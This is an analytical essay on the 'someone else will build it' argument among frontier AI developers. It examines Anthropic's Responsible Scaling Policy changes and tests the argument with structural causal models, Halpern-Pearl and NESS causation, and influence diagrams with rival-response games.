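# "If we don't build it, someone else will": replaceability as causal redundancy among AI developers

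## The argument and the models used to test it

The replaceability argument is that a developer of a dangerous technology has no reason to hold back, because another would build the same thing anyway. Arms sellers have long used this defence. It has also become a common answer to why companies that warn of catastrophe from advanced AI keep developing it. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models, and each can argue that the others would continue if it stopped.

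The defence rests on the claim that the outcome is causally redundant, meaning that several developers could each bring it about, so removing any one of them may change nothing. Computer scientists and game theorists have exact tools for checking such claims, and the tools are simple enough to learn on a small example.

### How developers put it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a brief version of the argument in September 2026. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he also called building it too fast reckless and proposed that the industry slow down. On December 6 he was more explicit that he objects to stopping while others continue. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution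 With Its Development* (2026), he posted that "Anthropic should not unilaterally pause" and neither should the American industry, but that they should join a global, verifiable pause that included China. He put the chances of such a pause at "very low".

By then, Anthropic had written similar reasoning into its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk that it first issued in September 2023. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In version 2.1, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

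Anthropic dropped the unilateral promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026. It cites a "collective action problem", since the overall risk depends on many developers. It argues that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the world could end up less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

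Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) cited three other reasons for the change: capability thresholds that had proved too ambiguous to support a public case for action, an anti-regulatory political climate, and higher-level safeguards that a single company would struggle to put in place. As an example of these safeguards, it pointed to the strictest security standard from the research institute RAND, which is meant to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model and which RAND calls "currently not possible". Executives, however, repeated the competitive reason. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports one executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without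 regulation.

### Three premises and a conclusion

Written out in full, the replaceability argument has three premises.

1. The rival premise: if this developer refrains, some other developer will build.
2. The sameness premise: the result would then be about as bad, and would come about as soon.
3. The no-difference premise: an act that does not change the outcome gives no reason against doing it and no blame for the outcome.

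The conclusion is that this developer has no reason to hold back, and bears no blame for the outcome if it builds. The rival and sameness premises are predictions, and together they imply that the outcome will be roughly the same whether or not the developer builds. The no-difference premise is an ethical claim that links this prediction to the conclusion. The argument concerns only the harm the technology does, so a law or a promise against building would still be a separate reason to refrain.

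The conclusion no longer follows if any one premise is removed. Suppose the rival premise is false because one company has a method that nobody else will find. If that company refrains, nobody builds, and its restraint prevents the harm. Or suppose the sameness premise is false because a rival would build six years later or with much better safeguards. Restraint then delays the technology by six years or leads to a safer product. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on making them safer. Finally, suppose both predictions are right but the no-difference premise is wrong. Most people would blame a looter who carries a television out of a shop that a crowd is stripping bare, even though he leaves the owner no poorer than the crowd would have.

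Developers' own statements rarely contain the whole argument. Amodei's remark about authoritarian powers is a version of the rival premise that names the rival. In the passages above, neither he nor Anthropic asserts the no-difference premise, so a reader who wants the full argument has to supply it.

Anthropic's stated case also departs from the sameness premise. If a pause by a careful developer would leave the world less safe, then that developer's building does improve the outcome. The replaceability argument assumes that the developer makes no difference, so a developer cannot consistently use both defences for the same outcome. Anthropic's defence also needs more evidence, since somebody has to show that the replacement would be worse. Anthropic came close to acknowledging the gap in its June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*. In a passage that Dawn quoted, the company wrote that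 a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a pause by several. Whether that change matters depends on who the new front-runner would be.

The commitments that Anthropic kept in February correspond closely to the argument's premises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The rival premise is then false, at least for a while. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. The sameness premise is then false, because careful rivals would produce something less dangerous than a careless Anthropic would.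 Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July 2026 update, still includes the appendix with these commitments.

Outside those cases, the February policy allows what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, which means arguing that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in its governance, must explicitly approve the risk report behind it. That is a real procedural check. But the argument depends heavily on the word "unavoidably", which implies that what rivals do is fixed, and the rival premise leaves open whether it is.

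### Three developers and one outcome

Imagine three developers, A, B and C. Each either builds advanced AI (written 1) or refrains (written 0). Let X be 1 if advanced AI exists by some given date, say the end of 2030, and 0 if it does not. One builder is enough, so the outcome follows an OR rule:

X = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1 or C = 1; otherwise X = 0.

This is most of a structural causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on others. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) sorts the variables into two groups. Endogenous variables, such as A, B, C and X, each have an equation. Exogenous variables represent whatever the model leaves unexplained, such as the mood of A's board on the day it votes, and contain all the randomness. Once the exogenous variables have their values, the equations determine everything else. The equations also have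 a direction, which one can draw as arrows from A, B and C to X. Changing A can change X, but intervening to change X, say by banning the finished product, does not affect A's earlier choice.

An intervention changes a variable from outside the model. To compute the effect of making A refrain, written do(A = 0), we replace A's equation with the constant 0 and leave every other equation unchanged. In *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025) distinguish causal models from models of correlation by this focus on intervening rather than observing.

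The distinction matters for the replaceability argument. Suppose chips are equally likely to be plentiful or scarce, and all three developers build when chips are plentiful and refrain when they are scarce. Advanced AI then never appears when A refrains, but only because scarce chips stop B and C too. Someone who studies the record might wrongly credit A's restraint. Under do(A = 0), chips are still plentiful half the time, so B and C still build half the time, and the chance of advanced AI is one half, rather than the zero observed when A refrains.

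Under the but-for test, an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without the act. The test applies the same method to a particular case, where one already knows what happened and asks what would have happened otherwise. Hammond and colleagues give the standard three steps: use the facts to update beliefs about the exogenous variables, make the intervention, and compute the result. If all three developers in fact built, chips must have been plentiful. If A is then set to 0 while chips stay plentiful, B and C still build, and advanced AI exists anyway.

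The table applies the test to every kind of withdrawal from that case. In each row, the choices of any developers not listed stay fixed.

| Who refrains | A, B, C | Advanced AI by the date? | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | This is what happened |
| A alone | 0, 1, 1 | Yes | No difference |
| B alone | 1, 0, 1 | Yes | No difference |
| C alone | 1, 1, 0 | Yes | No difference |
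| Any two | one 1, two 0s | Yes | No difference |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | No | A difference |

So A can truthfully say that its choice made no difference given what B and C did, and B and C can each say the same about their own choices. But the outcome would have been different if all three had refrained. A choice is pivotal if changing it, with the others' choices held fixed, would change the outcome. A's choice is pivotal in only one of the four possible combinations of B's and C's choices, the one in which both refrain.

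The example assumes the rival and sameness premises, so the table does not support them. It assumes the sameness premise by giving X only two values, so that a careful builder and a reckless one count as the same outcome, and so do a finish in 2027 and one in 2030. It assumes the rival premise by holding B and C at 1. Anyone who doubts either premise needs a richer model, with more values for X or an account of why B and C build.

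### Adding choices and payoffs

An influence diagram adds an agent's options and interests to a causal graph. Squares mark decisions, circles mark chance events and diamonds mark payoffs. The arrows into a square show which facts the agent knows when it makes that decision.

Suppose developer A gains 2 units of profit and prestige by building, and loses 10 if advanced AI exists, whoever built it. In a diagram for A alone, a square represents A's choice and a diamond represents its payoff. One circle represents whether at least one rival builds, which has probability q, and another represents whether advanced AI exists. Arrows run from A's choice and the rivals' circle to the advanced AI circle, and from A's choice and the advanced AI circle to the diamond. No arrow runs from the rivals' circle to A's square, because A must choose without knowing what they will do. If A builds, it gets 2 −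 10 = −8 for certain. If it refrains, it gets −10q on average. Building is the better choice for A once q exceeds 0.8. With these invented numbers, a developer that considers only its own payoff builds when it is more than 80% sure that a rival will, even though it expects a net loss.

That diagram treats B and C as things A can forecast but not affect. A multi-agent influence diagram gives B and C their own squares and diamonds. Hammond and colleagues extend Koller and Milch's earlier work on these diagrams to causal questions. Strictly, an agent in the diagram chooses a decision rule, which is a plan for what to do given what it observes, rather than the act it ends up taking.

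Suppose A builds, and B and C can watch A before choosing. B and C might follow the rule "build regardless of what A does" or the rule "build only if A builds". All three build under either rule, so the observed outcome is the same. But if A had refrained, B and C would still have built under the first rule, while under the second nobody would have built, so A's choice determined whether anyone did. Establishing the rival premise therefore requires knowing which rule the rivals were following, not just that they built. Whether they would have changed their rules if they had learned of A's plan in advance is a separate question.

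To work out which rules self-interested agents would settle on, game theorists usually start from Nash equilibrium, a set of plans in which no agent gains by changing its own plan alone. Vonk and colleagues illustrate it with a game of deterrence. One player, the deterrer, has threatened to retaliate if attacked and either means it or is bluffing. The other, the attacker, simultaneously either attacks or does not. If the attacker attacks and the threat is real, each player gets −1,000. If it attacks and the threat is a bluff, the attacker gets 1 and the deterrer −1. If it doesn't attack, a real threat gives the deterrer 1 and the attacker −1, and a bluff gives both 0. "Attack, bluff" is an equilibrium because the attacker would drop from 1 to 0 by not attacking, and the deterrer from −1 to −1,000 by retaliating. "No attack, real threat" is also an equilibrium. Because a game can have more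 than one, finding an equilibrium does not settle what the players will do.

If A, B and C choose without seeing one another's choices, and all three build, each gets −8 under the payoffs above. A developer that switched to refraining on its own would get −10, because it would give up the 2 units from building and still lose 10 from the others' success. None of them gains by switching alone, so all three building is a Nash equilibrium, although each would prefer the 0 it gets if nobody builds. The equilibrium check and the but-for test both change one developer's choice and hold the other two fixed. Moving everyone from −8 to 0 requires all three to refrain together, which is also the only change in the table that stops advanced AI from existing by the date.

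## Overdetermination, pre-emption and backup builders

The rival premise, that someone else will build the system if one developer refrains, is true whether the rival is already building or would start only once the first developer stopped. Under the but-for test, the first developer made no difference in either case. The two cases have different causal structures, but in both, the leading definitions of causation generally do count the first developer as a cause of the outcome, or as part of its cause.

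### Three causal structures

An outcome is overdetermined when several causes actually operate and each would have been enough alone, as when A, B and C all build and any one of them would have succeeded without the others. The equation is the OR rule introduced earlier. Three companies training comparable models at the same time, with similar chips and methods, would be an example.

In pre-emption, one cause operates and forestalls a backup that would otherwise have produced the same outcome. Leave C out, and let R be 1 if B is ready to build. Then:

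B = 1 if R = 1 and A = 0; otherwise B = 0.

X = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1; otherwise X = 0.

Suppose B has the chips and staff to build an advanced system but stays out of the market because A already serves the customers. A builds advanced AI and B does not. If we make A refrain, B's equation gives the value 1, so B builds and advanced AI exists anyway. A is as replaceable as it was when all three companies were building, even though it is now the only one that has built anything.

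Sometimes two developers are jointly needed, so that X = 1 only if A = 1 and B = 1. Suppose A has the only training method that works and B owns the only computing cluster large enough to run it. Either company could prevent the outcome by withdrawing, so A cannot truthfully say that others would do it anyway, even though others are involved. If C then buys an equally large cluster, X = 1 requires A and at least one of B and C. B and C can now replace each other, but A is still needed.

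The same acts can have different causal structures depending on how much the outcome requires. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) imagines one company dumping 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumping 60, after which the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, both companies were needed. If it takes 50, either was enough. If it takes 80, the larger amount was enough alone and the smaller was not. Two developers that each publish part of the research behind a dangerous system could be in any of these positions without knowing which.

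### The Halpern-Pearl definition

In the standard counterexample to the but-for test, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, yet her throw plainly broke it. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, calls the but-for test "painfully inadequate" as a general definition, though many legal texts still endorse it.

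The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the test but also applied it under altered circumstances. Their definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event, has three steps.

1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some permitted set of circumstances, changing the act would change the outcome.
3. The cause includes nothing superfluous. Without this step, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing could together count as the cause of a forest fire.

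Halpern and Pearl published versions in 2001 and 2005, and Halpern published a third in 2015. They differ over which circumstances step 2 permits.

The 2001 version, which Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out in full, lets us give other variables values that they did not actually have. To test A when all three developers build, we may suppose that B and C refrain. Advanced AI then exists if A builds and does not exist if A refrains, so A's building is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is B's and so is C's. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about an election won 11–0. No single vote passes the but-for test, but each of the eleven is a cause, because it would have been decisive if five of the others had gone the other way. (They also use the number of changes needed to grade responsibility.)

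A further condition limits this permission so that not everything counts as a cause. The act must still produce the outcome in the imagined circumstances even if we return variables along its causal path to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because his rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we imagine that Suzy does not throw but restore that fact, the bottle stays whole.

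The 2005 version tightens the condition. Suppose A publishes a method that only B could use, B ignores it, and C builds advanced AI by another route. The 2001 version counts A's publication as a cause, because it would have mattered if B had used the method and C had not built. The 2005 version requires the outcome to survive when we make only some of those imagined changes. If we remove C's building but leave B idle, A's publication produces nothing, so it is not a cause. (The case copies the structure of an example in Halpern, in which one man loads another's gun, the other never fires, and a third man shoots the prisoner.)

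Unlike the earlier version, the 2015 version lets us hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Holding B and C fixed as builders does not make A's choice decisive, because the outcome changes only if all three refrain. The cause is therefore the combination of all three choices, and each developer's choice to build is only part of it.

Being "part of a cause" need not make a developer less responsible. Halpern points out that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes under this definition, and proves that every such part counts as a cause under both earlier versions. Halpern also considers the distinction useful because it separates overdetermination from the case in which two developers are both needed and each is a cause in its own right.

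### When a backup is waiting

When B is only a waiting backup, the 2015 version counts A's building as a cause by itself, rather than only part of a cause, as it is when A's rivals are building too. B did not actually build, so we may hold B fixed at 0. If A then refrains, nobody builds and advanced AI does not exist. B's readiness is not part of a cause, because once A builds, the outcome is the same whether or not B was ready.

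One can object that the frozen scenario is bizarre, because A refrains and B is ready to step in, yet B does nothing, which contradicts B's own equation. Halpern acknowledges a similar difficulty with an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin then adds poison only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we freeze the poisoning, the antidote seems to have saved the victim's life, and all three versions count it as a cause of survival. But without the antidote there would have been no poison. Halpern addresses this by ruling out imagined worlds that are less normal than the actual one.

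The same remedy might rule out a world in which a ready backup inexplicably fails to act. The 2015 version would then give no grounds for calling A a cause. The 2005 version still would, because it lets us suppose instead that B was never ready. A's choice would then decide the outcome, and a world with no backup need not be any stranger than the actual one. So there is a good case that A caused the outcome, and it does not require supposing that a willing rival would have failed to build.

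A backup developer can also be one that is already building. Suppose all three developers are building, A finishes in 2027, and B and C would both have finished by 2029. If X records only whether advanced AI exists by the end of 2030, the OR rule treats this race the same as a three-way tie. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern argues that a model of pre-emption needs some variable whose value depends on which candidate was the actual cause. In a murder trial, that variable could be the side from which the fatal bullet entered. Here it could be which developer's system existed first. We can then hold fixed the two facts that B did not finish first and C did not finish first, which makes A's building a full cause under the 2015 version.

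Adding detail to a model can also change what counts as a full cause in a true tie. In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match were each enough to start a forest fire. If the model includes variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both, then each is a full cause under the 2015 version. Halpern defends this result by arguing that anyone who includes those variables presumably cares how the fire came about. Similarly, if a model has separate outcomes for advanced AI built by three companies and advanced AI built by two, each of the three is a full cause. A developer that describes the outcome only as "advanced AI exists" leaves out the facts that would show its own role.

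### The NESS test

Lawyers have another way of handling redundancy, the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. As Halpern states it in the 2014 paper, an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred, that together sufficed for the outcome, and that would not have sufficed without it. When A, B and C all build, the set containing only A's building is sufficient, and removing that event leaves the set empty. A's building is therefore a cause, and so are B's and C's, and we can conclude this without imagining any developer acting differently.

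The case of the waiting backup is harder, because the answer depends on what "sufficient" means. B's readiness guarantees that advanced AI will exist, since either A builds it or B does. If a logical guarantee is enough, B's readiness is a cause even though B built nothing. Halpern makes this kind of objection using Wright's example, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poisoned tea seems sufficient for her death, because either the poison kills her or something else kills her first.

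Wright answers that the set must be sufficient through a causal law whose conditions were actually met. Beckers shows how to express this in structural equations. The equation for X combines two laws, one leading from A's building to advanced AI and the other from B's. Only A built, so only the first law applied. A's building is therefore a cause, and B's readiness is not. Halpern had also constructed a version of the NESS test in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008). It agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition on all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered.

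| What happened | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | NESS, using causal laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each build, and one is enough | A is not a cause | A is a cause | A is part of a cause | A is a cause |
| A builds while B waits as a backup | A is not a cause | A is a cause | A is a cause | A is a cause |
| A and B build, and both are needed | A is a cause | A is a cause | A is a cause | A is a cause |

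Under some definitions of causation, a replaceable developer's building does not count as a cause of advanced AI. Beckers describes an earlier definition, by Beckers and Joost Vennekens, that in effect adds to the NESS test the condition that the alternative act would not also have caused the outcome. If A had refrained, B would have stepped in, so A's refraining would also have helped cause advanced AI. A's building therefore fails the condition. Beckers considers the definition's handling of pre-emption a defect and weakens the condition to fix it.

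Minor contributors have a better case. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison while Julie gives him a full one. Jane is not a cause of Bob's death under either the NESS test or the 2015 version, because Julie's dose was enough by itself. A small developer is in Jane's position if its work adds to what a leading company could have done alone, and it could cite both definitions in its defence.

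Dyrkolbotn rejects the verdict. If Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose, few people would say she played no part in Bob's death. The verdict also changes if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, even though both women acted exactly as before. Dyrkolbotn proposes asking whether an act contributed to the outcome, and Jane's did, whether she gave 1% of a lethal dose or 99%. That seems a better way to treat the small developer too, since the leading company's options shouldn't decide whether the small developer's work played a part.

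### Zero scores and disagreeing definitions

Measures of responsibility that compare one agent's act with an alternative can have the same problem with overdetermination as the but-for test. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2025) presents a measure for robots and vehicles that share space with people. It calculates the share of one agent's collision-free movements that another agent removed by departing from its expected movement. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30% of the pedestrian's safe movements, so the robot scores 0.3.

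George and colleagues then place a stationary agent between two others, which both accelerate towards it and leave it no safe movement. Each of the two scores 0, because the middle agent would still have had no safe movement if only the other had accelerated. Together, however, they removed every safe movement it would have had if both had stayed put. George and colleagues say that their measure covers only individuals and that such cases call for a measure of group responsibility. The same subtraction would give A, B and C a score of 0 each for the existence of advanced AI.

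Definitions that go beyond the but-for test also disagree with one another, especially when agents react to what others do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) describes an assassin who poisons a victim's water, and who would have poisoned it later if it had not been poisoned already. Changing the first act alone would not save the victim. If we extend the but-for test to sets of acts, the cause is the poisoning together with the assassin's later decision not to poison. Triantafyllou and colleagues find that odd, since the assassin held back only because the water was already poisoned.

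Their own definition starts from the same set, but treats an act as background if the agent would have had different information in the imagined alternative. That leaves only the poisoning as the cause. In the case of the waiting backup, A's building is the cause and B's inaction is part of the background, because B would have seen A refrain. The 2015 version also counts A's building as a cause.

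The two definitions give different answers when a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water and an assassin, seeing this, poisons the wine. The 2015 definition holds fixed that the poison is in the wine, where the antidote would have worked, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of the death. Triantafyllou and colleagues reject that result because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. A developer facing a determined rival might offer the same excuse. But the assassin's act is an obvious cause of the death because it passes the but-for test, whereas a waiting backup has done nothing that could take A's place as the cause.

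Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated a card game called Goofspiel to see how often the definitions diverge. Two teams of two bid cards for a prize in each round, and the team with the higher total wins the prize. At each of five deck sizes, they examined 50 games that the team under study failed to win and looked for the plays that had caused the failure. With six cards per player, the team made 12 plays in a game. In at least half of those games, two or more plays that Triantafyllou and colleagues would treat as background counted as parts of causes under the 2015 version, and three or more did under the but-for test. Correcting for this and for superfluous causes changed the two players' responsibility scores by a combined 50% to 112% in the most extreme games, depending on the scoring method.

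These figures measure departures from the researchers' own criteria, so they show that the definitions often disagree, but not which is right. The researchers also knew every player's decision rule. Nobody knows AI developers' decision rules that well, so disputes over who caused what would probably be harder to settle.

### From "no difference" to "no cause"

The replaceability argument is often right about but-for dependence. If B and C would have built advanced AI anyway, A's restraint would not have prevented it. This is enough for a developer that wants to know only what its restraint would achieve.

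Even if advanced AI would have been built without A, it does not follow that A caused nothing. If it did, the same reasoning would apply to B and C, and three companies would have built advanced AI without any of them causing it. The inference is even less plausible when the backup is idle, because it implies that the only company that built the system did not cause it to exist. Whether causing an outcome matters morally when it would have happened anyway is a further question. The no-difference premise needs a separate defence on that point, and a developer cannot provide one just by showing that a rival was ready.

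## Influence diagrams and the two meanings of "if we had not built it"

The tests for causation described so far change A's choice and leave everyone else's equations as they were. That is reasonable for rocks and bottles, but rival developers choose their own plans and may choose differently once they know A is out. "If we had not built it" can therefore mean either that A acts differently while its rivals keep their existing plans, or that its rivals know about the change and can adapt. The rival premise can be true under one meaning and false under the other.

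### What an arrow leaves out

An influence diagram shows which choices might affect an outcome, but not whether they do. Suppose B and C are certain to build. A's choice then makes no difference if one builder is enough, but determines whether advanced AI is built if all three are needed. Both cases have the same diagram, with arrows from A, B and C to advanced AI and from advanced AI to A's payoff. They differ only in the equation for advanced AI, which the diagram leaves out.

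All causal graphs have this limit. Hammond and colleagues explain that two variables with no open path between them are independent under every set of probabilities that fits the graph, but an open path guarantees only that they are dependent under at least one such set.

Tests that use these graphs to detect incentives have the same limit. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) studies control incentives. Roughly, an agent has a control incentive over a variable if a different decision would have changed the agent's expected payoff through that variable. The paper proves that a diagram with one decision is compatible with such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through the variable to the payoff. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. She could have a control incentive over attendance,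 which depends on her decision and affects test results, but not over student illness, which her decision does not affect.

The path from A's choice through advanced AI to A's payoff exists whether one builder is enough or all three are needed, so A's diagram passes this test. But if B and C are certain to build, A actually has a control incentive only when all three are needed.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that a diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. Such tests are most useful for ruling incentives out. In one of their examples, a university's grade predictor is given the high school an applicant attended, which may depend on the applicant's race. If the university removes the predictor's access to the high school, no path leads from race to the prediction, so the predictor has no incentive to respond to race in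 any model with that diagram. A developer that claims to be redundant must instead show that a path exists but makes no difference, which the graph alone cannot establish.

The value of information has the same problem. In the earlier single-agent example, q is the chance that at least one rival builds. Suppose A could find out what its rivals will do before choosing. It would build if a rival builds, getting −8 rather than −10, and refrain if none does, getting 0. When q is 0.5, this averages −4, whereas the best A can do without the information is −5, so the information is worth 1. When q is 1, the information is worth nothing, because A already knows that a rival will build. The diagram is the same in both cases, and by Everitt and colleagues' criterion it admits a positive value of information.

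The single-agent diagram also treats the rivals as a chance event. A gets −8 from building whatever its rivals do, so q matters only as the chance that a rival builds *if A refrains*. An analyst who estimates q from how rivals behave now, while A is building, assumes that they would not respond to A's withdrawal.

An analyst can draw an arrow from A's square to the rivals' circle and give the circle one probability for each of A's two choices. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar technique, which reduces a problem with several decisions to one by assigning plans to the later decisions. The analyst still has to supply the rivals' response, because the diagram does not derive it from what the rivals want. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes a related objection to the assumption that an agent's utility has no causal relationship to other agents' decisions, and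 discusses multi-agent influence diagrams as one way to drop it.

### Adding the plans to the diagram

Even a multi-agent influence diagram has no arrow to show that B's plan may depend on A's. Hammond and colleagues add such arrows in what they call a mechanised diagram. They also add a node for the decision rule, or plan, behind each decision, and one for the probabilities or formula that determine each chance event or payoff.

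An arrow from B's rule to B's act means that the rule determines the act. An arrow from A's rule to B's rule means that B's best rule may depend on A's. In a race between two developers who cannot see each other's choices, arrows usually run in both directions between their rules, forming a loop. If both developers choose the best rule they can, the loop is consistent only when each rule is a best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. Researchers can also assume that agents choose in other ways, such as settling for a rule that is nearly the best.

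Because of these arrows, the usual method of intervening can mislead. To compute do(A = 0), we replaced A's equation and left the others alone. In causal models, we ordinarily assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the rest, but Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games. B's "equation" is a plan that B chose partly because of what it expected A to do.

Whether B can see A's act also affects which arrows are necessary. If B cannot see the act, it has to guess what A will do, so B's rule depends on A's. If B sees the act before choosing, it can respond without knowing A's rule. The arrow from A's rule to B's rule then disappears, provided that B's rule gives a sensible response to everything B might see. Nash equilibrium alone does not require this, because a bad response leaves B no worse off if the situation it covers never arises.

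Like ordinary arrows, arrows between rules show only that dependence is possible. Whether B would change its plan if A withdrew depends on B's payoffs.

### Changing the act or changing the plan

A post-policy intervention changes an agent's act after all agents have fixed their decision rules, so we compute its effect by solving the game and then changing the act. A pre-policy intervention changes an agent's decision rule before the others choose theirs, so they can adapt to it. We therefore make the change before solving the game. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses pre-policy interventions to guide groups of learning agents towards a desired outcome, and describes them as cases in which some agents commit to a policy before others decide. With only one agent, changing the act has essentially the same effect as changing the decision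 rule, since nobody else can adapt.

Hammond and colleagues illustrate the difference with a job market. Half the workers are hard-working and half are lazy, and a firm can see only whether an applicant went to university. A worker gains 5 by getting a job, and loses 1 by going to university if hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard-working applicant, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard-working one. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees.

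Suppose a worker then has to go to university after all, but the firm doesn't know this when it makes its plan. The worker gets −1.5 on average if the plan is to reject graduates, whom the firm never expected to meet, and 3.5 if the plan is to hire them. Now suppose the firm knows in advance that every worker will go. A degree then carries no information about who is hard-working, and hiring is better for the firm on average than rejecting, so it hires everyone and the worker gets 3.5 on average. The worker goes to university in both cases, but only in the second can the firm plan for it.

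A game can have several equilibria, so a question about an intervention can have several answers. Hammond and colleagues define the answer as a set that covers all the equilibria consistent with the intervention. This lets one check whether a claim is true in every equilibrium or only in some, or work out the highest and lowest probability of an outcome. A developer that says "someone else *will* build it" needs the claim to be true in every equilibrium, or a reason to expect an equilibrium in which it is true.

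When we look back at a race that has already happened, we must also decide how much to keep of what we have learned about the rivals' actual plans. Under a post-policy change, we keep all of it. For pre-policy changes, Hammond and colleagues describe two options. The simpler one, which they mostly use, is to solve for everyone's plan again. The other is to keep any plan that the change could not have affected. Suppose a state laboratory had fixed its plan years before A made its own, and had built. Under the simpler option, we would discard that evidence and solve for the laboratory's plan again. Keeping it seems better here, since nothing A did could have changed the laboratory's plan.

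### Three kinds of rival

An invented example with two developers shows how much the two readings can differ. A and B each choose whether to build advanced AI without seeing the other's choice, and it exists if either builds it. We will set A's choice ourselves, so for now we need only B's payoffs.

A committed rival builds whether or not A does. Suppose the rival, B, earns 3 if it builds alone, 1 if both build and 0 if it refrains. B then does better by building, whatever A chooses.

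A backup rival, B, earns 3 if it builds alone, −1 if both it and A build, and 0 if it refrains. It therefore stays out while A is building but would build if it expected A to refrain.

A reciprocating rival, B, would rather nobody built but does not want to be left behind. B earns 2 if both refrain, 1.5 if it builds alone, 1 if both build, and 0 if it refrains while A builds. B therefore builds if it expects A to build and refrains if it expects A to refrain.

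The table shows how much B gains by building rather than refraining, and what happens when A's choice changes from building to refraining.

| Rival | B's gain from building if A builds | B's gain from building if A refrains | Starting point | Post-policy: B keeps its plan | Pre-policy: B can adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1 | 3 | Both build | B builds, so A is redundant | B builds, so A is redundant |
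| Backup | −1 | 3 | Only A builds | Nobody builds, so A is pivotal | B builds, so A is replaceable |
| Reciprocating | 1 | −0.5 | Both build | B builds, so A is redundant | Nobody builds, so A is pivotal |

Against a committed rival, A is right that its restraint would not have prevented advanced AI, whether B's plan stays fixed or B can adapt. Against a backup rival, A's choice is pivotal if B's plan stays fixed, but B replaces A if B can adapt. These results reverse against a reciprocating rival, where A is redundant if B's plan stays fixed but pivotal if B can adapt.

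While A builds, a committed rival and a reciprocating one look exactly alike, because both build and both gain 1 by building. They differ in what they would gain if A refrained, which nobody can observe while A is building.

Economists call agents' choices strategic substitutes when one agent's restraint makes rivals keener to build, and strategic complements when it makes them less keen. The backup rival's choice is a substitute for A's, since B's gain from building rises from −1 to 3 when A holds back. The reciprocating rival's choice is a complement, since A's restraint lowers B's gain from 1 to −0.5.

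A's restraint changes B's decision only if it changes the sign of B's gain, whichever direction the gain moves. The committed rival in the table is also a substitute, because A's restraint raises its gain from 1 to 3, but it would build either way. A rival whose gain fell from 5 to 4 when A refrained would be a complement, but it would still build.

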